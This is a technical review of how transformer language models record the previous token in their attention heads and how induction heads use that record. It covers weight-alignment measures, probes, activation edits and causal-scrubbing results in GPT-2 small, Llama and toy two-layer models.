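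Early in training, the model learned only how common each token was, and its errors fell on the ordinary test set but not on the harder one. Around step 2,000, the errors dropped sharply on both. At the same point, the diagonal score jumped and the two subspaces, until then about as aligned as at random initialization, became closely aligned. After training, the first-layer head also had a high previous-token score on uniformly random tokens.

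This timing alone doesn't show that alignment causes copying, since both could follow from some other change. Song and colleagues found stronger evidence by drawing the repeated segments from a fixed pool, so that a model could memorize them. With a pool of 1,000 segments, the measures developed as before. With 100 segments, the model could reduce its training errors by memorizing, but it did not learn to copy new segments, and the measures looked very different. So training on repeated text does not produce the alignment by itself.

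The model uses rotary embeddings, so its QK circuit is a different matrix at every distance, which complicates the measurement. Song and colleagues used the matrix for distance 0 and found no significant differences at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20. An induction head should rely mainly on the pairs of dimensions that rotate slowly. With a head dimension of 64 and a base of 10,000, half of the 32 pairs rotate by at most 0.2 radians over 20 tokens, so for those pairs the matrix is nearly the same at all of these distances.

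### A shared subspace in pretrained models

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and several of its previous-token heads and induction heads could be connected to each other. Song and colleagues propose that they all communicate through one low-dimensional subspace, which they call a bridge. In the ideal case,

W_OV ≈ V Uᵀ and W_QK ≈ U Vᵀ

for every previous-token head and every induction head, where the columns of U are directions for tokens and the columns of V are directions of the bridge. Both sets of columns have length 1 and are at right angles within their set. The product W_QK W_OV is then U Uᵀ, which has a strong diagonal. This is the compressed form of the pairing of embeddings and codes in the construction by Bietti and colleagues.

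To test this, they ranked the heads of several pretrained models by their previous-token and induction scores on repeated random tokens. They kept the high-ranking heads that formed pairs with a diagonal score of at least 2.3, up to ten of each kind. In GPT-2 small, L4H11 ranks first among the previous-token heads and L5H1 first among the induction heads. L2H2 is missing, although it has one of the model's two highest previous-token scores on random tokens. A head can therefore attend strongly to the previous token without matching the induction heads' keys well. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the two selected previous-token heads are in layers 11 and 17, and all six induction heads are in the layers immediately after them, 12 and 18.

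Song and colleagues exchanged W_OV matrices among the selected previous-token heads, leaving each head's QK circuit unchanged. The probability that the model gave to the correct tokens in the third copy of a random segment changed only mildly. It fell a lot when they instead used matrices from random heads outside the list. Exchanging W_QK matrices among the induction heads gave the same pattern.

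Song and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the heads are nearly interchangeable and share a subspace. The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two previous-token heads were in the same layer and attended perfectly to the previous token. Their combined output would be

W_OV(1) x_(i−1) + W_OV(2) x_(i−1)

If two heads attend to the same position, exchanging their matrices leaves the sum of their outputs unchanged, even if they write completely different codes into separate subspaces. The selected heads in GPT-2 small are spread over layers 1 to 9 and have imperfect attention, so exchanging their matrices does have some effect. But the model tolerates the exchange partly because these heads attend to the same place.

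The other experiment is more direct. Song and colleagues stacked the W_QK matrices of the selected induction heads and took the top singular directions on the key side as an estimate of the bridge, which had 50 dimensions in GPT-2 small and about 5 percent of the residual stream's dimensions in the other models. They then edited the quarter of all heads with the highest induction scores, 36 heads in GPT-2 small, in one of two ways:

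- The "keep" edit replaced W_QK by W_QK V Vᵀ, so that the keys could use only the bridge.
- The "remove" edit replaced W_QK by W_QK (I − V Vᵀ), so that the keys could use everything except the bridge.

In both cases the queries could still read the whole residual stream. On repeated random tokens, the remove edit greatly reduced copying accuracy, while the keep edit had little effect. Results were similar in the other models and on three further tasks, including one that required the model to repeat lower-case words in capitals.

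Some of the damage from the remove edit is expected, because the bridge consists of the directions that the induction heads' keys depend on most, and deleting them would damage those heads whatever the first layer had stored there. The keep edit is more informative. Ten induction heads with 64-dimensional keys could use up to 640 of the 768 dimensions if their key subspaces didn't overlap. The bridge has only 50 dimensions, fewer than the key subspace of one head, yet it was enough for all ten and for the other 26 edited heads.

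Song and colleagues computed the bridge from the induction heads alone, so neither edit shows what writes to it. Their evidence that previous-token heads do comes from comparing weights. In GPT-2 small and the other models, the highest-ranked previous-token heads and induction heads aligned much better than random pairs. They present the bridge as a conjecture and acknowledge that heads may compose through other mechanisms.

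### Counting shared dimensions instead

The K-composition score gives the most weight to the directions with the largest gains. Yamagiwa and colleagues consider this a weakness and propose the projection kernel, which ignores the gains. To compute it, take the two directions, one from each subspace, that are closest to each other, and call the angle between them θ_1. Then find the closest pair at right angles to the first pair, with angle θ_2, and so on up to the head dimension m. The projection kernel is

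PK = Σ_i cos²θ_i, with i running from 1 to m

PK runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to m for identical ones. If both subspaces are spanned by axes of the same coordinate system, PK is the number of axes they share, as in the "shared dimensions" column of the table above. If all the gains within each matrix are equal, PK also equals (m × score)², so a K-composition score of 0.125 between two 64-dimensional heads means complete overlap (PK = 64).

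Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an approximately normal distribution for the overlap between two random m-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, with mean m²/d. In GPT-2 small, the mean is 64²/768, or about 5.3 dimensions, and the standard deviation is only 0.11. They warn against using this distribution for significance tests because trained heads vary more than it predicts, even for types of head pairs that show little sign of a relationship.

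In a two-layer attention-only model from the TransformerLens library, the projection kernel was large only between the strongest induction head and each of the top two previous-token heads. The K-composition score was large for just one of these two pairs and relatively high for many unrelated pairs.

In GPT-2 small, the two measures largely agree across all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for output-to-key connections. But among pairs in the top 3 percent on either measure, where a researcher would look for circuits, the correlation drops to −0.11.

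To find out which measure is more useful, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs by each one and checked how well the top of the ranking picked out heads with known roles in a well-studied circuit that completes sentences with the correct name. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The table gives the values for output-to-key connections. The simplified score uses only W_K and W_O, not W_Q or W_V.

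| Model | Projection kernel | K-composition score | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.451 | 0.352 | 0.359 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.283 | 0.157 | 0.261 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.369 | 0.275 | 0.379 |

The projection kernel beats the K-composition score in all three models, but the simplified score comes close to the kernel in BLOOM-560M and slightly beats it in Qwen2. Much of the improvement may therefore come from looking only at the two matrices that meet in the residual stream. The known heads come from only one task, and all three models have fewer than a billion parameters. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the other measures might capture relationships this task doesn't involve.

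Because the projection kernel ignores gains, a weak direction that happens to overlap adds as much to it as the direction that carries almost all of the head's output. Suppose a head writes to two directions with gains of 10 and 0.1, and a later head reads one of them and one unrelated direction with equal gains. The projection kernel is 1 whichever of the two written directions the later head reads, but the K-composition score is 0.71 if it reads the strong direction and 0.007 if it reads the weak one.

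However, researchers often simplify a model's weights before studying them, in ways that leave its outputs the same. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this preprocessing changes K-composition scores substantially.

### What the weights leave out

All of these measures treat the heads as if their inputs were spread evenly in every direction. For a matrix A and random inputs x with C = E[xxᵀ], the average squared length of the output is

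E‖Ax‖² = tr(A C Aᵀ)

This equals ‖A‖_F² when C is the identity matrix. For real inputs, C is far from the identity, since token embeddings often fill only a small fraction of the dimensions. If a previous-token head has a gain of 10 for an input direction that no embedding uses and a gain of 1 for a direction along which embeddings vary, the unused direction accounts for 99 percent of ‖W_OV‖_F². The head's K-composition score with a later head would then depend almost entirely on whether the later head reads from an output direction that the previous-token head never writes to.

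The remedy is easy to apply for a first-layer head in a model that keeps position vectors out of the residual stream. The head's inputs are token embeddings, so we can compute C from W_E and the token frequencies without running the model. In later layers, the inputs depend on what earlier layers wrote, so estimating C requires running the model on text.

The scores also leave out layer normalization. If other heads write enough to double the standard deviation of the residual stream at the matching position, the match score there falls by half, even though no weight in the circuit has changed. In the earlier example with a match score of 10 and 1,000 other positions, this cuts the match's attention from about 96 percent to about 13 percent.

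Two heads can be aligned without one using the other's output. Song and colleagues selected ten previous-token heads, including L9H3, in GPT-2 small because of their diagonal scores. The ten induction heads they selected are in layers 5 to 9. L9H3 cannot supply keys to any of them, because a head's output reaches only heads in later layers.

The projection kernel has the same problem. In GPT-2 small, L4H7 is the head whose output overlaps most with the keys of later heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it attends mainly to the current position, so it passes on information about the current token instead of the previous one. The measures use W_O and W_V but not the attention pattern, so a head can write in the directions that later keys read without attending to the previous token.

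Song and colleagues' edits test whether a model uses the shared directions, but they change 36 heads at once in GPT-2 small. Showing that a particular previous-token head feeds a particular induction head requires changing only the connection between them, as Gibson and colleagues did in their small models, and checking whether the induction head still attends to the right token.

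## How accurately can the previous token be recovered from what was written?

Well-aligned weights make it possible for a head to record the previous token, but you can't tell from the weights how accurate the record is on a given text. The head may attend to BOS instead at some positions, and other heads may write in the same directions. To measure the accuracy, you have to run the model and try to recover the token from its activations.

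Recovering the previous token can mean reading its identity from the previous-token head's output, reading it from the residual stream, where that output mixes with the current token's embedding and everything the other heads write, or showing that the second layer uses it. The token may be perfectly identifiable from the head's output but ambiguous in the residual stream, or easy to read from the residual stream but have no effect on what the second layer does.

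### Finding the nearest code

You can decode a first-layer head without training anything, because the weights give you its code u_t = W_OV e_t for every token t. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute u_t for the whole vocabulary, which gives a codebook of around 50,000 vectors.
2. Run the model on random tokens and save the head's output h_i at every position.
3. Find the code nearest to h_i and check whether it belongs to the token at position i−1.

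The result depends on what "nearest" means. Take the earlier mixture at [B] in the text [Z][A][B]:

h = 0.60 u_A + 0.26 u_BOS + 0.07 u_B + 0.07 u_Z

Suppose again that these four codes have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A fifth token, [X], has a code of length 1.5, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the code for [A] and 0.5 with the code for BOS.

| Token | Dot product with h | Cosine with h | Distance from h |
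|---|---|---|---|
| [A] | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| [X] | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| BOS | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| [B] | 0.07 | 0.11 | 1.14 |
| [Z] | 0.07 | 0.11 | 1.14 |

The dot product gives [X], a token that isn't in the text, because its code is long and the leak from BOS adds to its score. Cosine similarity and distance both give [A].

Distance fails in a different case. Suppose the head gives 0.3 of its attention to [A] and 0.7 to BOS, whose code is a tenth as long as the others. The output is then a short vector at a distance of 0.70 from u_A and 0.30 from the BOS code, so the nearest code is BOS, even though the output's cosine with u_A is 0.97. Cosine is therefore the safest of the three, and it is also unaffected when layer normalization changes the length of the record.

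Whichever measure is used, the method fails when a wrong token has more weight than the right one. Suppose a blurry head reads the text " again and again" and gives 0.45 of its attention to the previous token, 0.25 each to the current token and the one two back, and 0.05 to BOS. At the second " again", the code for " and" has weight 0.45, but the code for " again" has weight 0.50 because that token is both the current one and the one two back. The method therefore returns " again" instead of " and".

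A proposition in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) shows how large this leakage can become. It concerns a two-layer model with hand-chosen weights, in which the first-layer head gives the previous position a score of 1 and all other positions a score of 0. At the t-th token, the softmax turns this into a weight of e/(t + e − 1) for the previous token and 1/(t + e − 1) for each of the others. If a token q occurs for the first time just before position t₁ and for the second time just before position t₂, the strength of the record of q is

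e/(t₁ + e − 1) at t₁ and (1 + e)/(t₂ + e − 1) at t₂

The extra 1 at t₂ is leakage from the first occurrence of q. For t₁ = 10 and t₂ = 50, the two strengths are 0.23 and 0.07. Choosing the nearest code also gives the wrong token whenever some other token has already occurred three times, unless the previous token also occurred earlier. Before normalization, the three copies have a total weight of 3, which is more than the previous token's weight of e. Multiplying all the scores by 10 replaces e with e¹⁰, about 22,000, which nearly eliminates the problem.

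For a head with sharper attention, the likely errors are confusions between tokens with nearly identical codes. In the mixture above, the leaked part has a length of 0.28. If its direction is random within the head's 64 dimensions, it causes about one error in 300 between two tokens whose codes have a cosine of 0.95, because the right token leads by 0.030 and the leak typically shifts the difference by 0.011. At a cosine of 0.99, the lead is 0.006 and the typical shift is 0.005, so about one in nine comes out wrong. Trained codes for " Ralph" and "Ralph" may well be that close, but a decoder that confuses them still recovers most of what an induction head needs.

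The previous token can be recovered cleanly in Rousell's *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation*, where the induction circuit is a short program compiled directly into weights. On the text A B … A, the read-out of the previous-token record at B is +1.03 for A and −0.04 for the other letters shown. If the alphabet has 26 letters and their codes are spaced as evenly as possible, any two codes have a cosine of −1/25, which would explain the −0.04. The weights were not trained, so this result is a reference point for trained heads rather than a prediction about them.

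A high score on the nearest-code test shows that the head's output identifies the previous token. For a first-layer head, the codebook is exact, so the test mostly measures the head's attention. The codebook doesn't apply to a head like GPT-2's L4H11, which reads a residual stream that four layers have already changed. For such a head, you would have to estimate each code by averaging the head's output over many positions with the same previous token.

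### Reading the whole residual stream

A head that copies the previous token's embedding unchanged passes the nearest-code test perfectly, but the order of the two tokens is lost in the residual stream. On random tokens, even the best decoder can only guess between the two orders, so it is right about half the time.

To find out what the residual stream contains, researchers usually train a linear probe, which is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying it by the residual stream x_i gives a score for each token, and training adjusts the matrix so that the token at i−1 scores highest. Researchers then test the probe on text not used in training.

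In ordinary text, a probe can often guess the previous token from the current one alone, such as " New" from " York", so it needs a control. Training the same probe on the token embeddings, before any attention layer has run, measures how accurate these guesses are. On random tokens, the current token gives no information about the previous one, so any accuracy above chance has to come from information that an attention head moved to the current position.

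A probe may also memorize its training examples. On a model with 4,096 entries per position and a vocabulary of 32,000, a probe has 131 million weights. Training one on scrambled labels shows how much it can memorize, and testing on held-out text keeps memorized examples from inflating its accuracy.

If the probe outperforms its controls, the previous token's identity can be linearly decoded from the residual stream. This doesn't show which head wrote that information, and the probe may rely on directions that don't affect any key in the next layer.

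### Probes for nearby tokens in Llama

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes of this kind on Meta's open models Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each of five targets, from the token three back to the next token, on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. They also trained probes on the embedding layer as a control for guessing.

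They tested the probes on short factual statements that the models completed correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama-2-7b. When the subject of the statement was a single token, the probes recovered the token before it at rates near 100 percent. The rates stayed near 100 percent after excluding cases where the previous token was BOS, which is easy for a probe to recover and came just before the subject in the 55 percent of statements that began with their subject.

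At the last token of a longer name, such as " Wars" in " Star Wars", probe accuracy for both the previous and current tokens drops within the early layers. Feucht and colleagues found the same drop at the ends of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles, but not at other kinds of tokens. On ordinary text from the Pile, accuracy for the previous and current tokens declined gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the next token rose.

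Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and suggest that the model is replacing the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name. They used the drop between layers 1 and 9 to pick out such units automatically. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9 percent of the sequences this method found in 500 Wikipedia articles were multi-token words or named entities. In Llama-3-8b, whose vocabulary is four times as large, the figure was 5 percent, so erasure corresponds much less closely to words in that model.

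I would read "erasure" cautiously, because each probe learns one linear code for all positions in a layer. If the model re-encodes the previous token differently at the ends of words, the probe fails there even though the information survives. Feucht and colleagues considered whether the probes had seen too few names in training. They found that names and other test sequences occurred at similar rates in the training text, and that probe accuracy showed no comparable drop on the first and middle tokens of names.

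The training set has only about 13 examples per token on average for Llama-2-7b and between three and four for Llama-3-8b, and most of these are of common words. A probe can miss a rare previous token because it never learned that token's code. The nearest-code method avoids this problem because it takes the codes from the weights.

These results show that large models hold a readable record of the previous token, and its quality depends on the layer and the kind of token. A probe several layers after the previous-token head can recover the token poorly even if the head recorded it accurately. The probes also don't isolate one head's contribution, because each layer of a Llama model has many heads and an MLP block.

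### Why the unembedding misleads

Multiplying a head's output by W_U gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For an induction head, the highest-scoring token is a reasonably good guide to what the head wrote, because the head's output is supposed to raise the logit of the token it copies. It is a less reliable guide for a previous-token head, because the second layer's keys, which use that head's output, read different directions than W_U does.

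Suppose W_U is the transpose of W_E, the residual stream has 768 entries, and the head writes a random code. The score for the true previous token [A] is then e_A · u_A, which is typically about 0.036 in size, the same as for any other token. The highest of the 50,000 scores is about 0.15 and belongs to an arbitrary token, which has about a one in 50,000 chance of being [A]. The nearest-code method still recovers [A] every time.

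The next table compares this head with one that copies the embedding unchanged. Both attend only to the previous token, and the text consists of random tokens.

| Test | Plain copy | Random code |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest code to the head's output | always right | always right |
| Best possible decoder of the residual stream | right about half the time | nearly always right |
| Top token after the unembedding | the previous token | almost never the previous token |
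| An induction head can match on the record | no | yes |

The "nearly always" in the second row comes from a short calculation. Only 64 of the 768 directions belong to the random code, so the part of the current token's embedding that falls in them has a length of about 0.29, compared with 1 for the code itself. Random codes in 64 dimensions can still be decoded with considerably more noise than that.

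Reading the output through the unembedding gives the wrong answer for both heads, as does the eigenvalue test for copying. In a trained model, the top tokens are more likely to be ones that often follow the previous token, or the previous and current tokens together, such as " mind" after "keep in". A clear result therefore shows the head's direct effect on the next-token prediction, not whether its output identifies the previous token.

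*The Hydra Effect* describes a related gap in large language models. Measures based on the unembedding capture a component's direct effect on the output, while switching the component off measures its total effect, and the two correlate much less than one would expect. Part of the reason is self-repair, in which experimenters switch off a layer of attention heads and a later layer appears to take over its function. Self-repair also limits what you can learn by removing a previous-token head. Even if the predictions don't change, the model may have been using that head's record of the preceding token and have a backup elsewhere.

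### Redirecting L4H11

Changing a head's output is a more specific test than removing it. If a later layer uses the record, a false record should produce a predictable error.

In an experiment on GPT-2 small, the experimenter changed what L4H11, the model's sharpest previous-token head, recorded. The prompt gets the model to repeat a string in which "turtle" follows "ninja". After repeating "ninja", the model gives "turtle" a probability of 99 percent, and most of the rest goes to variants such as "Turtle". The experimenter then edited L4H11's attention so that it recorded "pirate" as the token after "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The probability of "pirate" rose to 65 percent and that of "turtle" fell to 26 percent.

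This is a large effect. "Pirate" started below 1 percent, so the gap between the two logits moved by at least 5.5 in its favour. The new answer is also the one an induction head would give if it used the false record, which would be hard to explain if the edit had merely damaged the model.

The doubling gives L4H11 more influence than it normally has, and without separate runs for the redirection and the doubling, we can't tell how much each contributed. The 26 percent that stayed with "turtle" could come from other previous-token heads, such as L2H2 and L3H3, which still recorded the true order. The experiment also used a single prompt, and the published result is the final prediction, not the attention of the induction heads.

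A success of this kind proves that the model uses the head's output to select what to copy. The record could still be fairly inaccurate, because the induction heads only have to distinguish "ninja" from the other words in the prompt, not from 50,000 alternatives.

### What the second layer uses in a two-layer model

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* gives the most detailed test of whether a trained two-layer attention-only model uses the recorded previous token. The model has eight heads per layer. Its previous-token head is L0H0, and its induction heads are L1H5 and L1H6. Causal scrubbing replaces the parts of a computation that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with the same parts computed on an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model's loss should hardly change.

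The researchers used web text and kept only examples whose last token was one where induction tends to help. The model's loss on these examples was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on an unrelated text. This difference of 0.053 is the benefit of the induction heads, and the researchers scored each hypothesis by the share of the benefit that remained.

One experiment tested the record by letting the induction heads' keys depend on the real text only through what L0H0 copied from the position just before. The rest of the keys' input came from the unrelated text, including L0H0's attention weights and what it copied from other positions. This preserved 79 percent of the benefit, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.171.

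So the record from one head, at one offset, supplies most of what the keys need. The rest of the textbook account did less well:

| What the induction heads get from the real text | Share of the benefit that survives |
|---|---|
| Values only from the current token's embedding | 90% |
| Keys only from L0H0's record of the previous token | 79% |
| Queries only from the current token's embedding | 51% |
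| All three restrictions at once | 35% |

The query is the weakest part, and the first layer isn't supposed to matter there. When the researchers computed the keys from all the first-layer heads and the last three tokens, with the attention weights still taken from the unrelated text, the share for the keys rose to 91 percent.

These percentages measure how much the induction heads use L0H0's output, not how accurately the previous token can be decoded from it. The induction heads could lose a fifth of their benefit because L0H0 sometimes attends elsewhere, or because they also rely on other information that the test removed. A decoder might still recover the previous token from L0H0's output at almost every position.

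No one seems to have published a measurement of how accurately the previous token can be decoded in a trained two-layer attention-only model. The nearest evidence is the accuracy of similar models on tasks that need the previous token. Bietti and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer, with one head per layer and MLP blocks, on their task with trigger characters. When the triggers changed from sequence to sequence, it reached 95 percent accuracy after a trigger's first occurrence. With fixed triggers, it reached over 99 percent, compared with around 55 percent for one-layer models. The record of the previous token must therefore have been good enough for the model to find the right position nearly every time, though it only had to distinguish 65 characters.

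Bietti and colleagues also probed the weights, measuring how quickly each matrix learned to recall the right associations. The second layer's key matrix should ideally turn every first-layer code back into the token it stands for. You can test this by sending each code through the matrix and checking whether the best match is the right token, much like the nearest-code method with the model's own matrix as the codebook. These codes are clean, so a perfect score doesn't show whether the token can still be recovered when attention leaks to neighbouring positions or BOS.

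For L0H3 in the public two-layer model, the attention weights allow a rough forecast of accuracy on random tokens. Each neighbour gets only about 0.07 of the attention, which is too little to cause many errors. The main uncertainty is BOS. If its code is as long as the others and it gets 0.56 of the attention against 0.30 for the previous token, the noise is about 1.9 times as strong as the signal, and the plain cosine method would often return BOS. If its code is short, or if the decoder first subtracts it, recovery would be nearly perfect except among near-identical tokens. Both the attention weights and the code lengths could be measured in an afternoon.

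### Decomposing a toy induction model

The record of the previous token can also be studied through the weights, using parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied this method to a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer.

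The task uses a vocabulary of 128 tokens and a special token s, which appears in each sequence once at a random position and once at the end. The model has to predict m, the token that followed the first s. The first layer therefore has to move information from the first s to m, and the second layer has to move the identity of m to the final s. The table gives the number of pieces the decomposition found in each matrix and the average number active at each of the three relevant positions.

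| Matrix | Pieces in total | Active at the first s | Active at m | Active at the final s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, first layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Key, first layer | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Value, first layer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query, second layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Key, second layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Value, second layer | 11 | 0 | 5.05 | 0 |

This is the smallest form of the induction circuit, and the pieces reproduce the model's output almost exactly. The first-layer key piece aligns the representation of one position with the position vector of the next, which is the shift a previous-token head needs. When Christensen and Smith left the position vector out of the query at m, attention from m to s fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

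The first layer's single value piece is weak evidence that a previous-token record is simple in general, because in this task the layer only has to mark m with "the previous token was s", a yes-or-no flag that fits in one direction. A general previous-token head has to record any of the 128 tokens. The second layer's value matrix does something closer to this, and it needs 11 pieces, around five of which are active at a time. Christensen and Smith believe that this is because the identity of m has to be clearly separable at the final position.

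Two directions could in principle separate 128 tokens by placing them at evenly spaced points on a circle, but neighbouring points would differ in score by only about 0.0012. The model would have to multiply its scores by about 3,800 to give the right token a lead of 4.6. More directions allow a larger lead with smaller weights. The 11 pieces give only a weak indication of what a general record would require, since they serve the final prediction rather than a match in the next layer.

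The decomposition also shows that matching the original model's output doesn't guarantee matching its internal computations. The decomposed model's attention pattern diverges from the original's much more in the first layer (0.385) than in the second (0.002). This is probably because the first layer has no active query piece at positions that don't affect the answer, so its attention becomes uniform there.

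### The record in L4H11

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes each of the 72 attention and MLP weight matrices in the pretrained model GPT-2 small into 6,144 pieces. The method ties each piece to a feature of the model's activations, a direction that is active on only a small share of tokens and often has a recognizable meaning. The pieces therefore also form a sparse dictionary, which can be searched for features that encode the previous token.

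They examined L4H11 on one prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". At "went", the head attends to "John". Two value pieces that are active on "John" matter most for what happens next. One of them responds to "John" and the other to names in general. They feed two output pieces at "went":

- Piece 5690 is active on tokens that follow a name.
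- Piece 5608 is active on tokens that follow a name like "John", "James" or "Joan".

The record at "went" thus has a coarse part, which identifies the previous token as a name, and a finer part, which narrows it down to a group of similar names. This would be expected if similar tokens have overlapping codes.

The induction head L5H5 uses the coarse part. Its attention from the second "John" back to "went" depends mainly on a query piece for names and a key piece for tokens that follow a name. Deleting this pair from the weights removed the induction pattern completely. Matching on "some name" is enough to find "went" on this prompt, but it couldn't distinguish "went" from the token after "Mary". Cao and colleagues found no piece specific to the token after "John", and suggest that a decomposition with more pieces might find one.

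The missing piece may reflect a limit of the dictionary rather than of the model. The closest piece in L4H11's output, the one for names like "John", shows that the head writes more than the category.

The labels may not describe L4H11's output alone, because Cao and colleagues decide whether an output piece is active by reading the residual stream after the whole attention layer, which also contains the output of the other heads and of earlier layers. The model therefore has "follows a name" available at "went", but L4H11 need not be the only head that supplied it. L2H2, in the same circuit, also attends to the previous token. The deletion in L5H5 is firmer evidence, because it changes the weights and the attention pattern disappears, but it tests the head that reads the record, not the one that writes it.

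## Is the shift done by one head or by several?

In GPT-2 small, L4H11 and L2H2 belong to the same circuit and both attend to the previous token, so several heads may write the record at a given position. One head is enough, though, and the textbook circuit has only one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer that learns to predict labels from earlier item–label pairs. The small models of Bietti and colleagues and of Song and colleagues also had one head per layer. Because these models had only one head in the first layer, they don't show whether a model with more would use one or several.

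In some models with several first-layer heads, one stands out as the previous-token head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) labels L0H0 of a two-layer model "(primarily)" a previous-token head, judging by eye from the line just below the main diagonal of its attention plot. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a head with the same label supplied most of the information the induction heads' keys needed.

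In other models, several heads do the shift. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on sequences of two picture–label pairs followed by a picture from one of the two classes. To give the right label, the model has to record each picture at the label after it. They found three previous-token heads in the first layer. When they switched off heads in various combinations, any one of the three was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. No previous-token head was reserved for a particular induction head.

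This redundancy makes it hard to count heads by removing them one at a time. The second layer of the same model has eight heads. Accuracy stayed at about 98 percent when the strongest induction head was removed, and also when all the others were removed instead. Singh and colleagues warn that such removals can lead researchers to dismiss a head that does implement the function.

### A head that looks two back

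In the public two-layer model from TransformerLens, L0H3 is the previous-token head, but L0H0, in the same layer, also shifts information forward. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* measures L0H0's attention using only position vectors and finds about 0.59 on the token two back, 0.28 on the previous token and 0.10 on the token three back.

Offset 1 gets almost three times as much weight as offset 3, whereas a rotation by exactly two steps would give them equal weight. If the scores near the peak follow a parabola, as a cosine nearly does, the weights on offsets 1, 2 and 3 put the peak about 1.8 tokens back. The rotation account allows a fractional number of steps, since W_QK can turn the position vectors by any angle.

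With token embeddings included, the peak flattens further. L0H0 then spreads its attention over roughly the last five tokens, counting the current one, and writes a weighted average of their codes.

A two-layer model can't chain two previous-token heads to add the token from two positions earlier to an induction head's keys. The induction head is in the second layer, so both previous-token heads would have to be in the first, where neither can read the other's output.

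### Matching two tokens instead of one

A record of the previous token lets an induction head match on one token. That isn't always enough. Take the text

[A][X][B] … [C][X][D] … [A][X]

where the natural continuation is [B]. Both [B] and [D] come right after an [X], so with only a previous-token head their keys match the query equally well. To choose between them, the induction head also has to compare the tokens before the two [X]s.

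| Candidate | Token one back | Token two back | Matches the current [X] | Matches the [A] before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [B] | [X] | [A] | yes | yes |
| [D] | [X] | [C] | yes | no |

The information for the last column comes from both first-layer heads. At the final [X], L0H3 has recorded that the previous token was [A]. At [B], L0H0 has recorded that [A] is among the recent tokens, with most weight on the one two back. If u_k is L0H3's code for token k and v_k is L0H0's code, the induction head needs something like

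W_QK(induction) = Σ_k (β₁ e_k u_kᵀ + β₂ u_k v_kᵀ)

The β₁ term is the ordinary induction match. The β₂ term pairs the two heads' codes for the same token, and L0H3's output now feeds the query as well as the key.

*Induction head circuits for longer sequences* tests this on the same model. It puts zero to four shared tokens between the distinguishing token ([A] or [C]) and the answer ([B] or [D]), and averages over 1,000 random sequences for each length.

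| Shared tokens | Probability of [B] | Probability of [D] | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 6.13 |
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.14 |

With no shared tokens, this is ordinary induction. With one shared token, [B] is about five times as likely as [D], a preference that a single previous-token head can't support. The advantage shrinks with each additional shared token and disappears at four, when [A] is five tokens before [B] and nearly out of L0H0's reach. The induction head also gives slightly more weight to later matches, which favours [D], so the test slightly understates the model's ability.

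The post then changes the last [A] to [C], so that [D] becomes the right answer, and measures how much of the original logit difference each head accounts for. With one shared token, both L0H3 and L0H0 are important. With two or three, L0H3 matters less and L0H0 becomes the most important head in layer 0. This fits the account, because [A] is then no longer directly before the current token, so L0H3 can't record it there.

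This test measures only what the heads contribute to the query. The two texts differ only near the end, and the mask keeps that difference from reaching earlier positions, so the keys at [B] and [D] are the same in both runs. The evidence that L0H0 supplies the keys is its attention pattern.

L0H0's record also seems to contain little information about order. In another test, the text ends [X2][A][X1], and the sequences [A][X2][X1][B] and [C][X1][X2] each appear twice earlier. The pair [A][X1] never occurs earlier, so a strict match on the last two tokens finds nothing. The model's logit for [B] was still 5.61 higher than its logit for [X2], as if it had matched the recent tokens as an unordered set. The post doesn't present this as conclusive, but it is what one would expect from a head that applies the same W_OV to every token it attends to, because the order of two tokens then affects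 only the strength of each token's code.

### One copying head for each position back

A model can preserve token order by giving each offset its own head. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) construct a two-layer transformer for Markov chains in which the next token depends on the last k. Its first layer has k heads, and head i copies the token i positions back. The heads' outputs are concatenated instead of added, so each copy has its own block of the residual stream and the copies can't interfere.

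The second layer has a single head. Its score for position j, from the last position T, is

s_Tj = Σ_r β_r [x_(T−r+1) = x_(j−r)], with r running from 1 to k

The bracket is 1 if the two tokens are equal and 0 otherwise. For k = 1 this is ordinary induction. The softmax exponentiates the score, so if all the β_r equal β, a position that agrees in m places gets attention proportional to e^(βm). The matches don't have to be next to each other.

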